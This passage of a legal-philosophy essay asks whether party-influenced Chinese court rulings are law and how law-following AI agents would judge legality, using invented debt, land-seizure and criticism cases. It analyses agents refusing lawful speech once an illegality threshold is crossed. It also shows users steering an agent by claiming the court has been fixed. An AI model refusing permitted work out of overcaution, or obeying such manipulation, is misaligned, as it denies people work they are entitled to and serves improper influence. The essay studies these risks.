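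The evidence that the software affects new judgments is mixed. Liu and Li established that a model writes the first draft of the reasoning in Shenzhen. The software plausibly also changes who wins, since judges have reason to avoid deviation warnings, but this is an inference.

Courts then publish some of the new judgments. Each Shenzhen judge handles hundreds of cases a year, so a model almost certainly wrote some of the published reasoning. Nobody has counted how much. The 2022 opinion does not require courts to disclose that a model drafted a judgment, so readers may have no way to tell.

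The claim that language models learn from AI-drafted judgments is also partly an inference. Caixin's 2025 article noted that public, well-structured texts such as statutes and precedents make legal language models easy to train, so developers of legal AI have the means and motive to use Chinese judgments. But developers of general-purpose models may not disclose their training data, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a particular model has learned from AI-drafted judgments. Content rules may also limit what public chatbots in China tell their users.

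Caixin reported that 93 per cent of lawyers and trainees used AI, often to draft memos and summarise case files. An argument that a lawyer took from an outside model may therefore reach a judge whose own software learned from many of the same judgments. If that software produced the same argument, it would look like independent confirmation.

The loop could change the law that an outside system learns. Suppose courts have awarded between 20,000 and 80,000 yuan for a certain injury, with an average of 50,000, and the software warns judges about any award more than 20,000 yuan from the average. If judges avoid the warnings, new awards will fall between 30,000 and 70,000 yuan. If the court then retrains the software and tightens the limit to match, the range will shrink again. An AI system trained on the later awards would learn that the law clearly requires about 50,000 yuan, although no legislature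 or court had decided that. If 50,000 yuan was too low from the start, perhaps because the early cases came from towns where the main employer had powerful friends, the later judgments would contain less and less evidence of it.

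## Are the rulings of party-led courts law?

Almost any legal philosopher would count most Chinese judgments as law. When a court orders a company to pay for goods it received, it applies a public statute through a published procedure, and the company has no defense in the fact that a Party committee approved the court's president. Philosophers disagree about rulings that follow an unpublished instruction. In the Qianjiang tobacco cases, for example, a political-legal committee sent the court a memo instructing it to send every defendant to prison. Suppose the criminal statute allowed either prison or probation, so the judges could follow the instruction without breaking the statute. Whether the sentences were the law, or only what the court did, depends on what makes something law.

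### The practice that fixes what counts as law

H. L. A. Hart, an English philosopher, gave the most influential answer. He was a legal positivist, who held that the content of the law depends on social facts and not on its moral merit. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, he starts from a by-law of the Oxfordshire County Council. The by-law is valid because a minister's order authorised the council to make it. The order is valid because a statute authorised the minister, and the statute is valid because Parliament enacted it. The justification stops there, because the rule that Parliament's enactments are law does not rest on any further rule. Judges and officials simply use it. Hart calls it the rule of recognition, and compares it to the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre, whose own length could not be right or wrong.

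Officials seldom state their rule of recognition, so an observer has to infer it from what they accept as settling a legal question. For a legal system to exist, Hart requires that most people obey its rules and that officials share the rule of recognition as a common standard, criticising themselves and one another for lapses. Ordinary people need not accept that standard and may obey out of fear. Hart concedes that a society where only officials accept it might be "deplorably sheeplike" and that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse, but he sees no reason to deny that it has law.

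Hart's account does not require elections or independent courts. In a later chapter, *Laws and Morals*, he adds that a system's tests of validity need not mention morality or justice. *Internationalizing and Historicizing Hart's Theory of Law* applies the account beyond Western states, to legislative and judicial debates from some 1,500 years of Chinese legal tradition, and concludes that it generally holds there too.

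Chinese judges clearly treat statutes and judicial interpretations as law. It is harder to establish whether they also treat Party leadership as a source of law. The constitutional scholar Jiang Shigong, in *Written and Unwritten Constitutions*, argues that nobody can understand China's constitutional order without its unwritten constitution, which includes the relationship between the Party and the National People's Congress. Crout, in *Present Trends of Authoritarian Legality in China*, describes an "operational constitution" that has internal Party documents among its sources and Party leadership among its principles. If this means that a committee's instruction ranks with statutes as a source of law, the Qianjiang sentences would be legally correct as well as binding, and an agent that filtered out the Party's influence would forecast Chinese law incorrectly.

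Judges' obedience to party committees probably isn't enough to show that an unwritten constitutional rule requires it. Smith (2021), in *On the Informal Rules of the Chinese Communist Party*, warns that writers on the unwritten constitution often fail to distinguish rules from other features of politics. On Hart's test, a rule exists only where people treat a departure from it as a fault. A judge who ignores a committee can lose a bonus or a post, which looks like the penalty for breaking a rule. But judges might obey only because they fear the penalty, without accepting any rule.

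The conduct of the Party's central bodies is better evidence. They restricted committee opinions on individual cases in 2013 and forbade committees to decide judgments in 2015. Central leaders would have had no reason to do either if they accepted a committee's word as a source of law. Courts also leave the memos out of their judgments and base the outcome on a statute. A court's Party group must still carry out the decisions of higher Party organisations, which is evidence on the other side. But Party leadership seems to be part of the rules about who makes Chinese law and who chooses the judges, and it does not turn every instruction from a Party body into law.

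If so, whether a ruling can be legally wrong depends on how much the statute left open. Hart thinks every rule has a settled core and uncertain edges, and that courts make law at the edges. The Qianjiang court could choose between prison and probation, so its sentences were valid even though a committee chose them. If the committee had demanded the conviction of someone whose conduct the statute plainly didn't cover, the verdict would have been wrong under the statute.

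### Binding rulings that are wrong

A wrong verdict still binds the defendant. Hart explains why in another chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, using the example of a cricket scorer. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts because the rules make his decision final. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and everyone can see that he broke it.

Hart uses the example of a cricket scorer to reject the theory that statements about law are predictions of what courts will do. A player who says that his side has 40 runs is applying the scoring rule, as the scorer does. If the scorer writes down 39, the player's figure doesn't count, but his statement wasn't a failed prediction. Hart also imagines a game called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In that game a player can only predict what the scorer will choose. A few bad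 decisions don't turn cricket into scorer's discretion, but frequent ones eventually do, and Hart doesn't say how many it takes.

Whether predicting a court's ruling is the same as knowing the law therefore depends on which game the legal system resembles. In ordinary cricket, predicting the scorer's ruling is a convenient substitute for applying the scoring rule, but it gives the wrong score when the scorer cheats. In scorer's discretion, the scorer's ruling is all there is to know. Chinese commercial suits resemble ordinary cricket, because the central leadership treated local favouritism as a fault and reduced it. Prosecutions of critics are closer to scorer's discretion, because the statutes are vague about which criticism is lawful. Hart was describing whole legal systems, but one system could contain both games, much as Fraenkel's dual state contained two kinds of authority. Hart also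 accepts that even in an ordinary system, when it is unclear how a rule applies, people can only predict what the court will do.

### Unpublished instructions

*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) defends the distinction between the law that is and the law that ought to be. Hart's main critic, the Harvard law professor Lon Fuller, replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that official practice has to meet certain standards before it can be law at all. He imagines a selfish king whose word is the only law. The king forgets his orders, so he often punishes people who obeyed and rewards people who didn't. Later he tries to remember his orders, but he mumbles them so badly that nobody knows what he wants. Fuller argues that until the king connects his words to his actions, he has no law, not even bad law, and can't achieve his selfish aims.

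In a 1964 book, Fuller set out eight requirements for law, which *Declaring Law* (2025) lists. Rules must be general, public, forward-looking, clear, consistent, fairly stable and possible to obey, and officials must administer them as announced. An unpublished instruction fails the requirement that rules be public. If it contradicts a statute, officials who follow it also fail to administer the law as announced.

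Fuller calls a secret statute the greatest of legal monstrosities, but says that probably every modern state has had trouble with unpublished directions to its officials. The people who issue them often believe in good faith that they concern only internal organisation. The Qianjiang memo fits that description well. Party officials treat coordination as business between institutions, yet in Qianjiang it determined whether people went to prison. Fuller argues that under the Nazis the meaning of every law was in a sense secret, because an unpublished instruction could impose an outrageous interpretation on any published text.

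Fuller's main case concerns a German soldier who spent one day at home in 1944 and told his wife that it was a pity Hitler had survived the July assassination attempt. She wanted to be rid of him and reported the remark. A military court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him back to the front instead. After the war a German court tried the wife, who said she had merely reported a crime. One of the statutes she relied on, a 1938 law, punished people who "publicly" undermined the will to fight, but Nazi courts had generally applied it to private remarks as well. Anyone forecasting those courts' rulings would have correctly predicted that they would treat the husband's remark as a capital offence. Fuller asks whether Hart would really let the courts' habit determine what the statute meant.

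Fuller would not call a dictatorship's system law if its judges generally disregarded the statutes they claimed to enforce, its government cured its own illegality with retroactive statutes, and its party sent gangs into the streets when even retroactive statutes were inconvenient. Chinese courts are far from this in most of their work. Fuller thinks a legal system can exist to a greater or lesser degree, so he could say that China has more law in a contract dispute than in a coordinated prosecution. The rules that Party leaders ask the Supreme People's Court to issue would pass his test of publicity, because the court publishes them. The statute in the Qianjiang case was also published, but the defendants could not have known about the instruction that decided their sentences.

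Waldron (2008), in *Positivism and Legality*, finds that Hart never gave Fuller a clear answer. Hart seems to accept in some writings that a legal system must meet Fuller's requirements, such as publication, and to deny it in others. Joseph Raz, a later positivist, gave a clearer answer by distinguishing law from the rule of law. *A Conversation on the Rule of Law* (Adams and Zhai, 2025) quotes his view that law consists of standards that the organs of a political community enact, endorse or enforce. This definition doesn't require publication, so if Chinese courts regularly enforced an unpublished sentencing policy, the policy would be law, though a single memo about a handful of cases would hardly count as a standard.

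For Raz, the rule of law is a quality that a legal system can have or lack. Double Aspect's *Lost Virtue* (2018) recalls his comparison with the sharpness of a knife, which serves bad ends as well as good ones. His tests concerned form and procedure: clear, open and stable laws, independent courts, and an executive that obeys the laws authorising it to act. A ruling party could in principle write every statute, hold no elections, and still have the rule of law if it published its rules and left judges alone to apply them. On this view, China's problem is therefore the independence of its courts. Independence matters because people can plan their lives by the law only if judges will apply it, whoever made it.

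In *The Law's Own Virtue*, Raz (2018) revised this account to require that government action "manifest an intention to protect and advance the interests of the governed". Party leaders would say that their actions do, but the revision does little to help the Qianjiang committee, because an intention that officials record only in a closed file is not manifest to the people it affects.

### Extreme injustice

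The German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, writing after the fall of the Nazis, argued in *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (1946) that a statute's content can also deprive it of legal force. Because any statute gives people some certainty, he held that an unjust one remains valid unless its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. But if the lawmaker made no attempt at justice and deliberately betrayed equality, he thought the statute was never law. Radbruch warned of the "frightful dangers" in this idea and would have let only a higher court or the legislature declare a statute void.

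The Qianjiang sentences fall well short of this threshold. They may have been harsh on the least guilty defendants, but a prison term for illegal trading is not the kind of injustice Radbruch meant. His formula would be a stronger objection to long sentences for peaceful criticism, though people would disagree about whether even those are intolerable.

Another passage seems to apply to China more directly. Radbruch denies legal character to the enactments by which the Nazi Party claimed the whole of the state, ignoring the principle that every party represents only a part of it. Read alone, this would also deny legal character to the sentence on Party leadership in Article 1 of China's constitution. But Radbruch gives the example while discussing the Nazis' contempt for equal treatment, and he offers little argument for the principle. Chinese officials would reply that their Party represents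 the whole people, a claim that no election tests. Even someone who sided with Radbruch could still treat China's contract law as law, since Radbruch wanted to sacrifice as little legal certainty as possible.

Radbruch thinks that correctly predicting a court's ruling does not establish what the law requires, and the case he discusses longest shows why. Puttfarken, a clerk in the justice department, informed on a merchant named Göttig, who had written on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and to blame for the war. The court had Göttig executed, as Puttfarken had predicted. At Puttfarken's own trial, the prosecutor argued that he could have been sure the judges would pervert the law, and Radbruch agrees that a man who counts on a politically biased court and uses it to kill is a murderer.

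*Nazism, Legal Positivism and Radbruch's Thesis on Statutory Injustice* reads Radbruch's essay as dealing mainly with crimes that appeared legal, and less with the validity of statutes. Much of the essay is indeed about informers, judges and executioners. On that reading, it is more useful to a court judging what was done under a fallen regime than to a person who has to decide what the law is while the regime is still in power.

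### The principles behind the law

Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher, also rejected the positivists' view. As Dyzenhaus explains in *Dworkin and Unjust Law* (2022), Dworkin's ideal judge decides a hard case by working out the theory that shows the existing law in its best moral light. That theory's answer is the law, even if no official has ever stated it. Critics objected that the best theory of a wicked legal order might itself be wicked. In 1984 a South African law professor who accepted Dworkin's method urged the country's liberal judges to resign. He argued that white supremacy was the theory that best explained apartheid law, so judges had a legal duty to apply it in hard cases.

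The same difficulty arises in China. The Party's own theory is that the Party leads the people and forms their will into law, and this theory closely fits the country's institutions. A judge who adopted it would have a legal duty to follow Party policy wherever the statutes left a choice. A rival theory could start from the constitution's promise of free speech and its requirement that all parties obey the law. That theory is more attractive morally but fits less of what Chinese institutions do, and Dworkin's method leaves the interpreter to weigh moral appeal against fit. Neither theory makes the Qianjiang memo itself law, because Dworkin thought of legal rights as rights that people can demand in court, and nobody can demand anything under a memo that courts are not allowed to mention.

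David Dyzenhaus, who wrote *Hard Cases in Wicked Legal Systems* about South African law, thinks that judges under apartheid had better legal material to work with than the law professor allowed. Many of them refused to appear before the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the abuses of the period, pleading that Parliament was supreme and they had merely carried out its will. According to McCormick (2019), Dyzenhaus answers that the Roman-Dutch common law they had trained in contained principles incompatible with racial discrimination, which they could have used to interpret ambiguous statutes.

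Cameron (2017), in *Judges Justice and Public Power*, describes how South Africa's highest court won international recognition in the 1950s for reading apartheid statutes in light of fairness and due process. The government then appointed judges who were less opposed to apartheid. By the mid-1960s, in three cases about people detained for political activity, the court was rejecting readings that would have protected the detainees, even though the statutes were ambiguous enough to allow those readings. An observer who identified the law only by predicting the court's rulings would have concluded that the law had changed. Dyzenhaus could say that the law's principles were the same and the judges had stopped applying them.

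Chinese judges have no comparable body of judge-made principle and no power to interpret the constitution, and their superiors can overrule their reading of a statute. So the argument from a legal order's own principles can be made in China mostly where a statute, an official interpretation or a Party rule has already stated the principle.

### The standard inside Chinese rules

Some of those texts do state a standard for judging courts, so even a system designed for Party leadership has one. Article 131 of the constitution bars outside interference with the courts, and the legal scholar Liu Zifan has invoked it against court software. The 2015 rules also apply to the Party's own committees.

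These texts describe a court that decides each case itself, though the Party chooses its senior judges and shapes its general rules. Chinese officials say they want such a court. An agent that left a committee's instruction about a verdict out of its forecast would be predicting this court, not an American one. Sending the Qianjiang memo today would violate the Party's own rules, even though the sentences would still fall within the statute.

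*The Rule of Law and its Limits* cites a supporting remark by Raz that actions without legal authority cannot be actions of the government as government. The constitution gives judicial power to the courts, while the committees' powers come mainly from a Party regulation, so a committee's opinion on a verdict has no legal force until a court adopts it.

The standard is narrow, though. It doesn't cover the choice of judges, who may know what a committee wants without being told, or a higher court's reply to a request for instructions, or a decision by the adjudication committee, which statute permits. Many of its terms are in Party documents that the Party can rewrite. The people who enforce it also answer to the Party, though they have disciplined some officials for meddling. Hart's test is whether officials treat breaches as faults. By that test, the ban on private favours looks like a real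 rule of the system, while the ban on committee verdicts looks only partly accepted.

### Validity, legitimacy and the duty to obey

Whether a ruling is law is a separate question from whether the people behind it have a right to rule (legitimacy) and whether anyone has a moral duty to obey it. Hart deliberately separated these questions. He wanted people facing a Nazi statute to say that it was law but too evil to obey, because he thought everyone could understand that, while many would not believe that it was not law at all. Green (2008) goes further and argues that law is by its nature morally fallible and makes some kinds of immorality possible. On either view, finding that Chinese rulings are legally valid does not imply moral approval of them.

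A ruling can be valid law under Hart's account without having the legitimacy that O'Keefe and colleagues gave as a reason for having AI agents follow the law. Someone can accept that account, agree that a ruling shaped by the Party is valid Chinese law, and still reject the Party's claim to speak for the people.

Doubts about legitimacy don't cancel every duty to obey, however. A driver in Beijing should stop at a red light because other drivers rely on it, and a company that loses an ordinary debt case should pay because it owes the money. Conversely, a legitimate government can pass a law so unjust that people may disobey it. In both cases the duty depends on what the rule does and who relies on it, which can be very different for a contract judgment and a critic's conviction.

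If law is only a fact about what officials do, as positivists hold, Fuller could not see how it creates a duty that a person has to weigh against conscience. Dyzenhaus agrees that positivists face a puzzle in explaining how social facts create authority. A positivist can reply that the duty comes from something else, such as fairness to people who rely on the rules. But then an official, or an agent acting for one, can't justify carrying out a ruling merely by showing that it is valid.

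Dyzenhaus also separates whether a citizen should obey an unjust law from whether a judge should impose it on someone else, two questions the debate tends to merge. Radbruch held judges to the stricter standard. He thought a judge should pursue justice even if he might die for it, though he accepted that a judge who feared for his life had a legal defence. A judge in Qianjiang risked losing a bonus or a post. If the statute allowed probation, he could have disobeyed the committee without breaking the law by considering each defendant separately and sending only some of them to prison.

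## What would an AI do if it predicted these courts' rulings?

The judges in Qianjiang had read the committee's memo and could have looked for a lawful way around it. An AI agent usually has only published texts and a prediction of the ruling, and it must decide whether an act is legal before any court considers it. In most matters, an agent that predicted Chinese courts' rulings and treated them as law would do what a careful local lawyer would advise. But where one side has influence over the court, it would help favoured companies and officials break statutes, and it would refuse to help a critic whom the court would convict. The filtered prediction rule corrects this only if the agent can tell whether the Party's guidance is an improper influence or part of the law.

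### Four rules and one threshold

An agent could judge the legality of an act in at least four ways. Under the prediction rule, it estimates how a court would rule. Under the filtered rule, it estimates how the same court would rule without improper influences. It could also ignore how courts tend to rule and apply only published law, meaning statutes and judicial interpretations. Or it could form its own reading of the law as a whole, including the constitution, and might conclude that a judicial interpretation goes further than the statute allows.

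Whichever rule it uses, the agent will often be unsure, so it needs a level of risk at which it refuses. O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent should sometimes be able to act even when it predicts that the act may be unlawful, partly because it is hard to foresee how a law will apply, but they don't name a level. Suppose every agent refuses when it puts the chance of illegality at 30 per cent or more. This figure and all the probabilities in the next three cases are invented.

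Forecasts of real lawsuits leave plenty of doubt too. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) measured how well one can forecast civil suits from the court record alone, mainly by comparing each case with the most similar earlier ones. Outcomes were substantially predictable, but only a small share were nearly certain. More information sharpened the forecasts in clear cases but did little for hard ones, so an agent can't always bring its doubt below its threshold by reading more.

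### Three cases

Suppose a company in a county town doesn't want to pay a supplier in another province for machine parts it has bought. The company is the county's largest employer, and the local government protects it. When the supplier claims its money, the company tells the AI agent that runs its accounts to withhold payment. O'Keefe and colleagues don't insist that agents obey every law, so suppose also that this agent's designers required it to obey the law on ordinary debts. The agent estimates a 90 per cent chance that judges would order payment if no one interfered. But it also estimates an 80 per cent chance that a local official will intervene, in which case the company always wins. The chance of a ruling against the company is therefore 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. Few real companies are likely to have had such reliable protection, since the 2014 court reform changed the winner in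 only about one such suit in thirty.

In the second case, a county government wants a village's land for an industrial park. Suppose the published law entitles the villagers to a hearing and the county refused to hold one. A villager challenges the seizure in court, and the county tells its AI agent to send out the demolition orders anyway. If judges decided the case without interference, there is a 70 per cent chance that they would find the seizure unlawful and a 30 per cent chance that they would excuse the missing hearing as a minor defect. However, the agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the local Party committee has asked the court to uphold the seizure and that the court will comply. The chance that the court will rule the seizure unlawful is therefore 0.1 × 0.7, or 7 per cent.

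The third user is a resident who asks her agent to post an accurate but angry account of how a county official spent public money. Prosecutors could charge her with "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a loosely worded offence. A Beijing court convicted the lawyer Pu Zhiqiang of it over his microblog posts. Because courts convict nearly every defendant, the agent estimates a 95 per cent chance that a court hearing her case would convict her. It guesses that the chance would be 25 per cent if the judges had no political guidance.

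The table shows each agent's estimate of the chance that the act is illegal and what the agent then does. All the figures are invented. Where the filtered rule has two results, the first applies if the Party's guidance counts as improper, and the second applies if it counts as part of the law.

| What the user wants | Prediction rule | Filtered prediction rule | Published law only | Agent's own reading |
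|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company: withhold the payment | 18%: withholds | 90%: refuses | 95%: refuses | 90%: refuses |
| County: send the demolition orders | 7%: sends them | 70%: refuses; or 7%: sends them | 80%: refuses | 75%: refuses |
| Resident: post the criticism | 95%: refuses | 25%: posts; or 95%: refuses | 50%: refuses | 15%: posts |

Under the prediction rule, the company and the county both get what they want. In the county's case, the local Party leadership directs the government that instructs the agent, and it also guides the court whose expected ruling makes the order count as legal.

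The same forecast is useful to the supplier. Filing the suit is legal under all four rules, and if the supplier has an agent too, that agent should tell it that its chance of winning is 18 per cent, not 90. A plain forecast therefore helps someone decide whether to sue, but does little to restrain someone deciding whether to pay. The forecast that Holmes's bad man wanted was not meant to restrain him either.

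The resident's case depends on what the agent predicts. If prosecutors charge very few people over such posts, her overall chance of conviction might be one in a thousand, and a bad man would post. Under the prediction rule, the agent instead estimates her chance of conviction if a court heard the case, which is 95 per cent. That figure comes only from cases prosecutors chose to bring, so the agent judges an ordinary complaint by the worst ones.

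Published law gives firm answers on the debt and the hearing, but not on the post. The offence's wording could cover an angry post or not, so the agent needs a theory of interpretation to decide. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues ask whether a law-following agent should be a textualist, who keeps to the words, or a purposivist, who asks what the law was for. They treat this as a choice that designers have to make openly. Until someone makes it, an agent that gives each reading a 50 per cent chance will refuse to help, so a vague offence will silence more people than a clear one.

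An agent that interprets the law itself can consider Article 41 of the constitution, which gives citizens the right to criticise any state organ or official, though not with fabricated facts. It therefore concludes that the post is probably legal and publishes it. The resident may then go to prison, because the agent's interpretation doesn't bind the court. She would want to hear the 95 per cent figure before deciding, even from an agent that doesn't regard it as a statement of the law. Kolt and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to give legally valid justifications for their decisions, which would at least let people see when an agent's interpretation was unusual.

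A lower threshold would not solve these problems. If agents refused at 10 per cent, the company's agent would refuse to withhold the payment under the prediction rule, but the county's agent would still send the demolition orders. The resident's agent would refuse to post even if it relied on its own reading of the law.

### Party guidance in the filter

The filter works well in the debt case, because Chinese rules forbid an official to telephone a judge to help a local company. Shanghai Daily's *List for officials who tamper with law* reports that violations under the 2015 rules include interceding for a litigant and overstepping one's authority by giving directions on a case. Article 4 forbids courts to carry out any official's demand that breaches their legal duties or procedures. The Supreme People's Court told courts the same in August 2015. Cao's *Courts ordered to report interfering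 officials* (2015) lists Party officials among those covered, along with military officers, heads of state-owned enterprises and retired officials. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Official interference or leadership* (2015), the court also issued measures against court staff who pry into cases.

The land seizure is harder because, under official doctrine, the Party committee is supposed to lead the court. If the committee's request counts as improper, the seizure has a 70 per cent chance of being illegal and the agent refuses. If the request counts as part of the law, the chance is 7 per cent and the agent sends the orders.

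The agent could average the two estimates, giving probability *w* to the view that the guidance is improper. Its estimate for the land seizure is then 7 + 63*w* per cent, which reaches 30 when *w* is about 0.37. So the county's agent refuses unless it is fairly confident that the committee's guidance is law. For the post, the estimate is 95 − 70*w*, which falls below 30 only when *w* is above 0.93, so the resident's agent refuses unless it is almost certain that the guidance is improper. If *w* is between these two values, the agent refuses both the county and its critic because of the probability it has assigned to a dispute in legal philosophy, not because of anything it knows about Chinese law.

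An agent could treat all Party guidance as equivalent to a bribe, but it would then have to leave out every judicial interpretation that Party leaders had requested. If it treated all of the guidance as law, its filter would remove little besides private favours. Ling Li, who collected the committees' local rules, describes China's constitutional reality in *"Rule of Law" in a Party-State* (2015) as a "dual normative system", in which the Party and the state are structurally integrated. On that description, someone who tells an agent to follow Chinese law still has to say whether that includes the Party's norms.

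### Xi's distinction as a filter

Xi distinguishes the Party as a whole from its individual officials, which suggests a middle position. He says there is "a clear boundary" between a committee that decides a matter with "political and procedural integrity" and one that overrides the law. In an earlier speech, he condemned officials who bend the law for personal gain.

A filter based on this distinction would remove influence that breaks the law, comes from someone acting without authority, or serves a private interest. It would keep guidance that a Party body gives through approved channels on a question the law leaves open.

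In a variation of the debt case, the request comes from the county's Party committee instead of one official. The committee meets, agrees that the company is too important to fail, and asks the court to rule for it. Nobody takes a bribe, and the meeting is properly recorded. The law still requires a buyer who has received the goods to pay, so the committee is overriding the law and the filter removes its request. The agent refuses to withhold the money, as it would have if it had simply applied the statute.

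In the land case, judges could reasonably disagree about how much the missing hearing matters. A committee that asks them to be lenient is choosing between outcomes the law permits, so Xi's test doesn't filter out its request, and the forecast is again 7 per cent. With Xi's distinction, the filtered rule therefore agrees with published law where the law is clear and with the plain forecast where it isn't. It differs from both only when private interests decide an open question, as when the court president intervened in the Shaanxi flat sale.

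The 2015 rules are stricter than the speeches because they let committees coordinate cases but not decide a judgment, even when the law allows either result. An agent that filtered its forecast by those rules would remove a committee's request to uphold the seizure. But a committee can ask the court to "bear the project's importance in mind", which is arguably coordination, and a judge will understand it as a request to uphold the seizure. Chinese rules also allow court leaders to be involved in some cases. Finder and Papagianneas's *Guidance on the Special Handling of Four Types of Cases* describes a 2021 opinion of the Supreme People's Court that requires special handling and the involvement of court leaders in politically or socially sensitive cases. A disputed land seizure could easily be sensitive, in which case a filter built from Chinese rules would have to keep that involvement in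 the forecast.

In the resident's case, the filter may find no improper influence to remove. No committee has to instruct a judge to convict her if judges already know the leadership's general policy on such speech, and under Xi's distinction that policy belongs to the Party as a whole. So the agent refuses. The official she criticised may have asked the police to arrest her, which would be a private abuse of power. But that request affects the charge, not the ruling, so a filter that covers only influences on the court would miss it. A better filter would also check whether anyone would have charged her without the official's request.

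To apply Xi's distinction, the agent would need to know who approached the court, whether a Party body had authorised the approach, what was requested, whether anyone stood to gain and what the judge would have decided otherwise. Court staff have to record interference, so some of this should exist on paper. Radio Free Asia's *China's Judicial Reforms Won't Shake Party Hold on Courts* cites a 2015 report in the *Global Times*, a newspaper close to the Party, that litigants would be able to check the records. It also quotes analysts who doubted that much would change soon. Caixin Global's *Chinese Officials Warned Against Meddling in Court Cases* (2021) describes a nationwide inspection in which officials were still being urged to follow the rules.

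A law-following agent decides before it acts, when there is usually no lawsuit, case file or interference yet. It could therefore learn at most how often officials have interfered in similar cases, even from complete and open records.

### Instructions the agent can't see

Hidden instructions can defeat the filter even when everyone agrees on what it should remove. Suppose an agent learns about land seizures from 100 published judgments in cases where the county skipped the hearing. In 90 of them, a committee secretly asked the court to uphold the seizure, and the court did. In the other ten, the judges decided for themselves and found seven of the seizures unlawful. The agent sees 93 judgments for the county and seven against. All 100 cite statutes, and the 93 explain that a missing hearing is only a minor defect.

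From those texts the agent would reasonably conclude that the law excuses missing hearings 93 per cent of the time. It could not filter out the influence of the instructions, because they appear nowhere in the data and their effect looks like ordinary legal doctrine. Its filtered forecast would be 7 per cent, the same as its plain one, though the true figure for judges ruling without instructions was 70 per cent. To recover that figure, it would need to know which ten judgments were free of instructions.

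The problem exists elsewhere in a milder form. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues note that judicial opinions often intentionally omit parts of the reasoning, which limits their use as data. The missing part in most legal systems is the judge's own thinking, but in China it may be someone else's decision. A commentator quoted by Supreme People's Court Monitor says that local Party and government officials tend to leave judges notes or give them direct instructions when they want to protect local interests.

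Secrecy also lets a user manipulate the agent. Suppose a county official tells the agent that the committee has already settled the matter with the court. The agent can't check this, but under the prediction rule the claim alone makes it judge the seizure less likely to be illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues would bar an agent from counting on its own power to bribe or intimidate a judge. An agent in a party-state would also need a rule about its user's power over the court, and about how far to believe a user who claims to have it.

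### One interpretation, every agent

O'Keefe and colleagues see a danger in one American district judge changing the law for every agent, even if the judge acts in good faith. Honest judges whom nobody can pressure still have odd legal philosophies and make mistakes, and a mistaken ruling would do more harm in a system that applied one judge's view everywhere than in a decentralised system. China deliberately gives the Supreme People's Court the power to change a rule nationwide, and the court's Party group asks the Central Political-Legal Committee for instructions on important judicial interpretations. A single unpublished instruction could therefore lead to a published rule that changes the behaviour of every agent in the country.

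Kolt and colleagues see it as an advantage that an aligned system's target updates "automatically" when legislatures amend the law or courts reinterpret it, with no need for a developer to rewrite anything. How well this works depends on who can change the law and how quickly others can object.

People respond to a new interpretation at different speeds and to different degrees. Suppose one raises the chance that a certain kind of post is illegal from 25 to 35 per cent, and that the highest risk people will accept is spread evenly from zero to 100 per cent. The share of people willing to post would fall from 75 to 65 per cent. But if they all used agents that refuse to publish anything with more than a 30 per cent chance of being illegal, that share would fall from 100 per cent to zero. A small change in wording would have the effect of a ban, possibly without anyone at the court intending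 it.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, uses China as its example of "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens its controls and then suddenly loosens them. People would ignore some of each change, but AI agents tied to official rules would apply all of it, so ordinary life would change as abruptly when controls loosened as when they tightened.

Having all AI agents change their behaviour at once would sometimes help the weaker side. The 2014 reform that curbed local favouritism had not reached every court after seven years, whereas an interpretation requiring prompt payment of outside suppliers would reach every company's agent immediately, and a county government couldn't delay it. Such simultaneous changes would strengthen the central leadership against both local officials and critics.

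An agent that follows only published law must follow the new interpretation. So must an agent that predicts court rulings, with or without a filter, because the courts will apply it. An agent with its own reading of the law could decide that the interpretation exceeds the statute. But copies of one model would share that reading, and a single update by the developer could change it in all of them. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a randomly chosen panel of judges as a safeguard, but this has no equivalent when one court writes the rule for all the others.

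### The loss of leeway

Much law works tolerably because people don't follow all of it. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who observed that officials adopt some rules for simplicity without expecting full enforcement. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues compare agents that comply automatically with "perfect enforcement", in which technology catches or prevents every breach. They note that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. They add that moving from selective to comprehensive monitoring of Europe's data-protection rules could mean enforcing some rules more strictly than legislators intended.

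In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (2026), the German legal philosopher Klaus Günther compares a concrete speed bump with a device that holds a car to the speed limit. A driver can still take the bump too fast and damage her car, but the device removes the decision. Günther thinks that a norm, unlike a program for a machine, leaves people able to deviate, and that this is why we can hold them responsible. If machines comply for them, people may lose the habit of judging whether a rule is right. He quotes the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argued in 2008 that perfect enforcement would weaken a society's ability to change "unjust or unwise laws". O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

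In late 1978, farmers in Xiaogang, a village in China's Anhui province, secretly divided their collective land among households, which the rules of the time forbade. The leadership later made household farming national policy. If the farmers had needed a law-following AI to draw up their agreement or keep their accounts, it would have refused, and officials would have had one less successful experiment to copy.

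In the resident's case, the prediction rule would remove an unusual amount of leeway. Suppose the police bring charges over one critical post in a thousand. People who write their own posts publish the other 999 without trouble. If everyone relied on agents that predicted courts' rulings, none of the thousand would appear, because the agents would consider only how a court rules on a charged post and not how rarely posts are charged. The police would get complete compliance without any extra work.

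One could reply that this leeway was never worth much. A person who posts because the police usually don't bother is relying on their tolerance, and a vague offence that most people technically commit lets officials punish whomever they dislike. If everyone obeyed, officials would have fewer charges to use against people, and everyone would see the harm a bad rule does. The reply is stronger where the public can vote out the people who made the rule. Günther warns that a state that knows a great deal about its citizens is more threatening when its lawmaking is less democratic and open. In China, ignoring a bad rule is one of the few ways ordinary people can show leaders that it doesn't work.

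Günther sees the matter as one of degree, and the same is true for agents. As long as the resident can type the post herself, an agent's refusal only inconveniences her. The refusal matters much more if agents come to handle most writing and publishing, or if platforms accept posts only from agents that have proved they follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest something similar for government systems, which could refuse to deal with other agents that aren't verifiably law-following.

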